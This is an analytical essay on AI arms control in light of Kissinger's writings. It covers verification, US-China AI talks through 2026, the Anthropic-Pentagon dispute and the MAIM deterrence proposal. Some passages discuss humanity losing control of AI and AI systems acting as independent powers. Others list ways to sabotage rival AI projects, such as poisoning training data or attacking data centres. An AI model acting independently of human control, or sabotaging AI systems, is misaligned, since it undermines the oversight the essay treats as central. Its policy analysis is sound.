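- Governments led the development of nuclear technology, but private companies lead in AI and are likely to give too little weight to national interests.
- Nuclear weapons need large industrial plants and are physical objects that a rival can count. AI is digital, and its deployment is difficult to observe.
- Arms control took decades, and AI moves too fast for long negotiations. The essay calls for restraints before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years.

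Kissinger and Graham Allison's article "The Path to AI Arms Control" rejects both a pause in AI development and a global governing body because either would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. It argues that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. In 1946 the United States proposed handing all atomic weapons to a UN authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own bombs.

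This argument is roughly right about a state acting alone, but it is weaker against a pause that both sides adopt and can check. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Kissinger helped to negotiate, both superpowers limited missile defences, a technology meant to keep them alive. Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, while Kissinger was his national security adviser, and another treaty signed in 1972 banned them. That treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and AI plainly is valuable. A pause would therefore need very good verification, and the case against it depends at least as much on the difficulty of measurement as on sovereignty.

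Kissinger and Allison's own proposals were modest. They suggested that President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping meet, perhaps that November in San Francisco, and tell each other how they judged the risks and what their countries were doing about them. American and Chinese scientists would advise the two leaders. Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI would follow, and eventually an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants.

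Rejecting a global authority is consistent with proposing an agency, because the authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the weapons, whereas the IAEA leaves the recognised nuclear powers their arsenals. An AI agency on the IAEA model would probably bind the United States and China less than other countries. That would make it easier for them to accept, and Kissinger's 1957 definition of a legitimate order requires little more than acceptance by the major powers.

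### Can rivals measure each other's AI?

The essay weakens the claim that nobody can count AI. Kissinger and Allison write that only the United States and China have the computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models, and they want American safeguards to include continuous assessment of that capacity. That capacity consists of chips, whose sales analysts can follow, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and can be photographed by satellite. The chips also determine how many copies of a trained model can work at once. The book therefore understates what a state would need to use a leading model on a large scale when it says that AI runs on relatively small machines.

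Anyone can also compare public models by running them on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and test, while Cold War analysts had no comparable access to Soviet missiles.

But such comparisons do not measure the balance between the two countries. A laboratory can withhold its strongest model, so the real gap could be wider or narrower than the gap between public models. The gap may also differ from task to task, and a general staff would care more about cybersecurity than about an average of many benchmarks.

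Benchmark scores also do not show what armed forces can do with a model. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger said that a technological edge is not decisive if its owner cannot explain what it is for. The United States had a decisive nuclear advantage during the Korean War and found no way to use it.

So premise 2 is about half right. Rivals can estimate each other's computing power and the capabilities of each other's public models, but they know much less about secret models and military applications.

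Verifying an agreement is harder than estimating strength, because the other side may be trying to cheat. Lamberth and Scharre describe three approaches: intrusive inspections, rules about a weapon's observable features, such as its size or payload, and limits on computing hardware. They also cite a trade-off that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified, in which the transparency that proves compliance may expose weaknesses the other side can exploit. Kissinger raised the same worry at the 2021 event, saying that warning an adversary about a danger might teach him something he had not yet developed.

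More recent work concentrates on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI development and deployment that uses thousands of advanced chips. The paper finds that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

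Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, is more doubtful in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He points out that counting algorithms, or discovering everything an algorithm can do, is much harder than counting missiles. A rule about very large training runs would avoid some of this difficulty, since inspectors could watch the chips. But they couldn't tell from the chips whether an army had changed a few lines of code to let a reconnaissance drone choose its own targets. States may well learn to verify how much AI their rivals train and run long before they can verify what their rivals' forces do with it.

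### Is it better to agree early?

Militaries give up a weapon more easily before they rely on it, which supports the book's fourth step. But governments that regulate a new technology often misjudge how it will develop. Before the First World War they banned poison gas only when projectiles delivered it, and at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters. The rules for submarines required them to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which left the submarines exposed to even lightly armed ships.

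The later ban on blinding lasers has held. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, without specifying their power. Lamberth and Scharre see this as a way to avoid the problem of prediction. The ban suggests that early rules on AI will last longer if they prohibit a use than if they describe a device.

Rules that a state can break by accident are fragile. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. AI that behaves in ways its operators did not expect could break an agreement in a similar way.

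### Washington and Beijing since 2023

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks before Kissinger died, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Diplomats and experts from the two countries met in Geneva in 2024. According to Sullivan, the talks produced no significant results, though the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. That November the two presidents jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

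The statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and talks with the Americans would separate China from Russia. Sullivan remarks that hardly any reasonable person would argue for giving AI control of nuclear weapons. But according to Huttenlocher and colleagues, the Soviet Union reportedly explored the kind of system the statement excludes, one that, once switched on, could detect an incoming nuclear strike and send out launch orders without further human action.

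In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Xi and President Trump agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *The Age of AI* had urged the major powers to talk, if only to develop a common vocabulary, and even this has proved awkward. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but China's state news agency, Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026).

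Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

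The meetings between leaders that Kissinger and Allison wanted have taken place, and the agreement on human involvement covers more than nuclear weapons. AI still has no counterpart to the IAEA.

By the 1957 definition, this is a small amount of legitimacy. The two governments have agreed on a permissible method of war, or at least on a forbidden one. But a rule is tested when following it requires a sacrifice, and so far neither government has visibly given anything up. The word "involved" is also vague. Huttenlocher and colleagues distinguish a human "in the loop", who has to authorise an action, from one "on the loop", who only monitors the system. One army could require an officer to approve every strike, another could have an officer watch a screen, and both could claim to be keeping the agreement. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted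 to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The incident channel looks more like a product of shared fear. Its premise is that something will go wrong and that neither side wants a war over it. Kissinger would not have thought less of it for that, since the book attributes the nuclear treaties partly to "a mutual recognition of peril". In the Cold War, though, fear eventually led to limits that required each superpower to give something up and that the other could check. The United States and China had announced no such limit on AI by early December 2026.

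The plan to share testing methods may matter more than the statements of principle. If both governments tested models in the same way, they would be closer to the "congruent assessments" of each other's strength that the book says a balance requires. But Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices, and a government can explain how it tests its models while keeping the results secret.

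## Genesis and the question of who the great powers will be

The talks between Washington and Beijing assume, as Kissinger had since 1957, that governments are the parties that must agree. He questioned this in his last work, *Genesis* (2024), written with Mundie and Schmidt. Some of the argument in its chapter on security also appears in their article *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, November 2024), which describes the nation-state as only a few centuries old and possibly unsuited to the age of AI.

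### The AI security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. The *Foreign Affairs* article applies this to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leaders already suspect that a small advantage in AI could decide a future war. Whoever first held a superintelligence would probably want to stop anyone else from getting one, and would assume its rivals had the same plan.

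The holder might be able to do this without a war. Stuxnet reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. A more capable program could sabotage a rival's AI research while the rival's scientists searched for faults that did not exist. It could also fill the rival's media with false stories alarming enough to turn the public against AI. Governments and companies that feared such attacks would stop publishing their research, or publish misleading results. Each would plan for the worst and put speed and secrecy before safety.

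At a Harvard event with Graham Allison, Schmidt gave a further reason for haste, saying that a lead of a few months may grow because the leader also improves faster. According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), Allison warned that a side that feared permanent disadvantage might strike first.

Secrecy does not work perfectly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on atomic fission, and correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb. But he could not tell from their silence how far the project had got, and a government that knows only that a rival is building a bomb is likely to assume the worst.

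The article does not mention *A World Restored*, but the two arguments are closely parallel:

| Step | The 1957 argument | The AI security dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every state feels some threat, because it lives among others it does not control | Every leading state fears that a rival will reach superintelligence first |
| 2 | A state could remove the threat only by neutralising every possible opponent | The first holder could remove it by keeping superintelligence from everyone else |
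| 3 | Its absolute security would leave all the others absolutely insecure | The others would depend on the holder's goodwill |
| 4 | No major power will accept this | Rivals race, hide their work or sabotage the leader |

In 1957 Kissinger thought a state could get absolute security only by conquest. With AI, a head start and some sabotage might be enough, which would be easier to attempt than conquest and harder to see coming.

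The parallel also makes the idea of a revolutionary power harder to apply. In 1957 Kissinger used the term for an unusual state that no concession could reassure. In the AI security dilemma, an ordinary frightened government has a reason to seek a monopoly simply because it expects its rivals to seek one. Rivals would then find it very hard to tell a revolutionary power from a frightened one, and Kissinger had given little attention to the risk of confusing the two.

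### Would superintelligence bring absolute security?

The parallel holds only if superintelligence could neutralise an opponent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals, for instance by crippling their infrastructure, while they still had usable nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the nuclear weapons too, perhaps by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down every missile. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to absolute security in the 1957 sense, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities retains some security.

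Experts disagree about whether anyone could win such a monopoly. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti call the belief that the first actor will gain overwhelming superiority the "dominance doctrine". They contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will probably lose control of the AI, in which case no state wins.

Sceptics also point out that most wars are limited. Governments commit only part of their strength to a particular political aim, and will and patience often matter more than technology. The United States withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021 despite being far ahead technologically, and it had found no use for its nuclear advantage in Korea.

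This is a good argument about the wars that states usually fight, but it does less to remove the dilemma, because a government deciding whether to tolerate a rival's lead has to consider the worst case, which is losing its nuclear deterrent. The sceptics are more persuasive about beliefs. If governments treat every advance in AI as a step towards dominance, they will race for capabilities that would never have made them dominant.

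### Whose acceptance would count?

Under Kissinger's definition, an international order is legitimate only if all the major powers accept it, so it matters who those powers are. The *Foreign Affairs* article describes several possibilities.

If one state came to dominate, the result might be a "hegemonic stasis". Kissinger's definition is almost no help in understanding such a world, because all the major powers trivially accept an order when only one is left. Schroeder's account of 1815 suggests that weaker states can tolerate a leader that restrains itself. But Britain and Russia each had to reckon with the other, whereas nobody could hold a state with a strategic monopoly to its promises.

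A new equilibrium of AI-equipped states would be closest to the Vienna order. Governments can sign agreements and order their armies to comply, though they would still struggle to measure each other's AI. The article says that the concert of nations held partly because of "the inherent equality of the players", and that the world would be far less predictable if some states adopted AI much faster than others. This account requires more equality than the 1957 theory does, and more than the powers at Vienna had.

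Small groups with freely available AI might manage to govern and defend themselves without a state. Schmidt, in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, notes that a company that releases an open-weight model gives up control over its use, and that AI has no equivalent of the agreements restricting exports of enriched uranium and plutonium. No leader could accept rules on behalf of everyone who had downloaded a model. Kissinger's 1957 definition of legitimacy does not require the consent of groups too weak to overturn the order, but such groups might still use AI to make a biological weapon. The major powers would then share an interest in policing them, and an agreement on how to do it would be legitimate by that definition even if none of the groups had a say.

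Religious communities are a stranger possibility. The article points out that Christianity, Islam and Hinduism have all been larger and lasted longer than any state, and suggests that faith might replace nationality as the main object of loyalty. Kissinger once tested a model made by the AI company Anthropic by asking it to design a religion that would spread rapidly. Losey writes in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* that Schmidt thinks the detailed answer first made Kissinger fully understand the power of AI.

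Some faiths have a head who can make promises for them, but many do not, and believers can always split away. A faith that claims to be valid for everyone and tolerates no other also shows one of Kissinger's two signs of a revolutionary power. The Westphalian rules let states with different religions deal with each other, but they would help little if the religions themselves were the powers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

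Companies are the most plausible rivals to governments because they already build the leading models. In the article's scenario, they form alliances that take over some functions of states and compete for users instead of land. In *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a favourable review of *Genesis*, Coleman considers this perhaps the book's most compelling insight and asks whether such companies are "quasi-sovereign".

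A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which Schmidt has disclosed an investment, is a useful test. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) reports that President Trump told every federal agency the next day to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which stops contractors from using its models on defence contracts.

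The Pentagon relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results:

- On 26 March a federal court in California blocked one designation while the case continued, and it later ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that the government had based the designation on the company's public comments about safe uses of Claude, and had violated its right to free speech, according to Mealey's' *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.
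- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national-security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

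Anthropic was able to refuse the government's terms, and the government responded by excluding the company, not by seizing its models. But Anthropic sought protection from the courts of the state it was quarrelling with, which a sovereign power does not do. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the label, describing the company in terms no court would use for a great power. MeriTalk quotes the court as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's access to vital AI during a war.

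The dispute also suggests that a company's acceptance of a rule gives a foreign government little assurance. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term, and China could not have relied on it because the Pentagon was free to reject the term and look for another supplier. The US government could make a more dependable promise, since it can set rules for its own armed forces whichever company they buy from.

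For now, AI companies look more like powerful subjects of a state than members of an international order. But one dispute in one country cannot refute a forecast about what companies may become, and a government with no alternative supplier would have had less leverage.

### AI as a power and as a mediator

AI systems might also act on their own. The *Foreign Affairs* article warns that practically independent AI would replace the balance of power with "a new, uncharted disequilibrium". *Genesis* is more hopeful. In a passage that Losey quotes, Kissinger and his co-authors expect there to be several superintelligences, which might keep the world in equilibrium better than humans can by "acting as countervailing forces".

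This is the old balance of power with machines as the powers, and it leaves out the powers' acceptance of the order. Kissinger thought that states come to accept an order because it gives them some security, which they would risk by attacking it. The article raises the question of what would restrain a machine that feels no pain, and gives the example of a chess program that might play to the last pawn if it had never learned how games end. It is also unclear what a machine's promise would bind, because people can copy or retrain the machine. Hendrycks and colleagues would tie every AI agent to a human legal entity and postpone any decision on AI rights. Under that plan, humans would still be the ones who accept rules and answer for breaking them.

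A more modest hope is that AI could mediate between rivals. It might find "globally optimal solutions" to their conflicts, and they might trust its impartiality as a couple in a bitter divorce trusts a mediator's.

Kissinger's 1957 definition does not specify where a settlement has to come from, so if all the major powers accepted a machine's proposal, the order would be as legitimate as one that Metternich had drafted. But however good a proposed division of territory was, it would have no legitimacy in Kissinger's sense if one major power rejected it and was ready to fight over it.

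Calling a settlement "optimal" also obscures the hardest part of most disputes. Somebody has to tell the machine how much weight to give to nationality, history or military safety, and the rivals often disagree about those weights. In 1938 a program instructed to draw borders by nationality would probably have given the Sudetenland to Germany. Hitler would have accepted that border, but his acceptance would have taught Britain and France nothing about whether he would stop there.

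Each side would also want to know who had built the mediator. China would hardly trust an American one, and the two countries could build one together only if they already agreed on a lot. According to Losey, Schmidt recalled that AI systems could play the board game Diplomacy as well as Kissinger could, but players of a game have accepted its rules before they start.

Leaders would then have to defend the result at home. By 2014 Kissinger thought that citizens had to consider an order just, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the machine reached its answer. *Genesis* warns that AI could bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, 2024). The Kirkus review of the book suggests that people and their leaders may object to giving up their free will, even to a machine that always chooses correctly.

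A machine's solution can be legitimate if the parties understand it well enough to defend it and remain free to refuse it. If they depended on the machine so heavily that they dared not refuse, the machine would be closer to a ruler than a mediator.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Several reviewers found *Genesis* vague about what to do. Publishers Weekly called its advice to develop AI in keeping with humanity's "moral convictions" a "vague cop-out", and Bayesian Investor's *Book review* found the book "frustratingly abstract and vague". Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, finds two concrete proposals: an international body to license AI facilities and a protocol for the United States and China to manage the dangers together. He asks how the international body would punish violators, and whether other countries would accept permanent subordination if the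 two powers agreed. The complaint of vagueness is partly fair, because the book proposes institutions but does not explain why states would accept them, which was also a weakness of *World Order*.

Schmidt's next proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, co-written with Hendrycks, was much more specific. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with espionage. They could then secretly tamper with training data or make chips fail, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and bomb it as a last resort. According to the paper, this deterrence already exists and needs no "lengthy treaty negotiations" as long as states recognise their situation. A few months earlier, *Genesis* had listed sabotage among the dangers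 of the AI race.

In its simplest form, MAIM is a balance of power without legitimacy, because nobody has to agree that sabotage is permissible or that the arrangement is fair. Kissinger's 1957 objection to relying on force alone applies here, since comparing two countries' strength does not show which AI projects are bids for dominance. A data centre that runs consumer chatbots can look much like one that is training a dangerous model.

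Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend several shared rules. Rivals would tell each other which kinds of attack they consider more serious, allow inspections to distinguish acceptable projects from destabilising ones, and agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. These are agreements about aims and methods, so a lasting version of MAIM would need some legitimacy after all. The balance would come first and acceptance afterwards, which is the order that Kissinger described in 1957 and Schroeder disputed.

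Schmidt's earlier work with Kissinger contains a serious objection to MAIM. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, but MAIM has to stop a project before it succeeds, so rivals must know roughly how far it has got. *The Age of AI* warned that after a successful pre-emptive attack there might be no way to know whether it had been justified. The *Foreign Affairs* article adds that a sudden breakthrough could reverse everyone's positions, and that companies may put data centres on the sea floor or in orbit. A government might therefore strike too late, or start the war it feared by attacking a harmless project.

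*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial answer. Advanced AI takes so many chips that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still compromise it. The threat of sabotage also gives a government a reason to admit inspectors, who could show that its project was harmless. The inspectors might be AI systems that examine secret code and report only whether it complies with agreed limits. An impartial machine seems better suited to this job than to drawing borders, because the parties would already have agreed on the rule. But AI inspectors do not yet exist, and satellites would not help detect a breakthrough that needed few chips.

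Some of the recommended attacks also fit poorly with deterrence. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this gives a saboteur cover. Such an attack could delay a rival, but a government that blames its own engineers for the failure has no reason to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that growing prosperity will lead to détente, and that states will then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and negotiate how to share the benefits. The rivals would then have to hold the long negotiations that deterrence had let them postpone, and agree on who controls the superintelligence.
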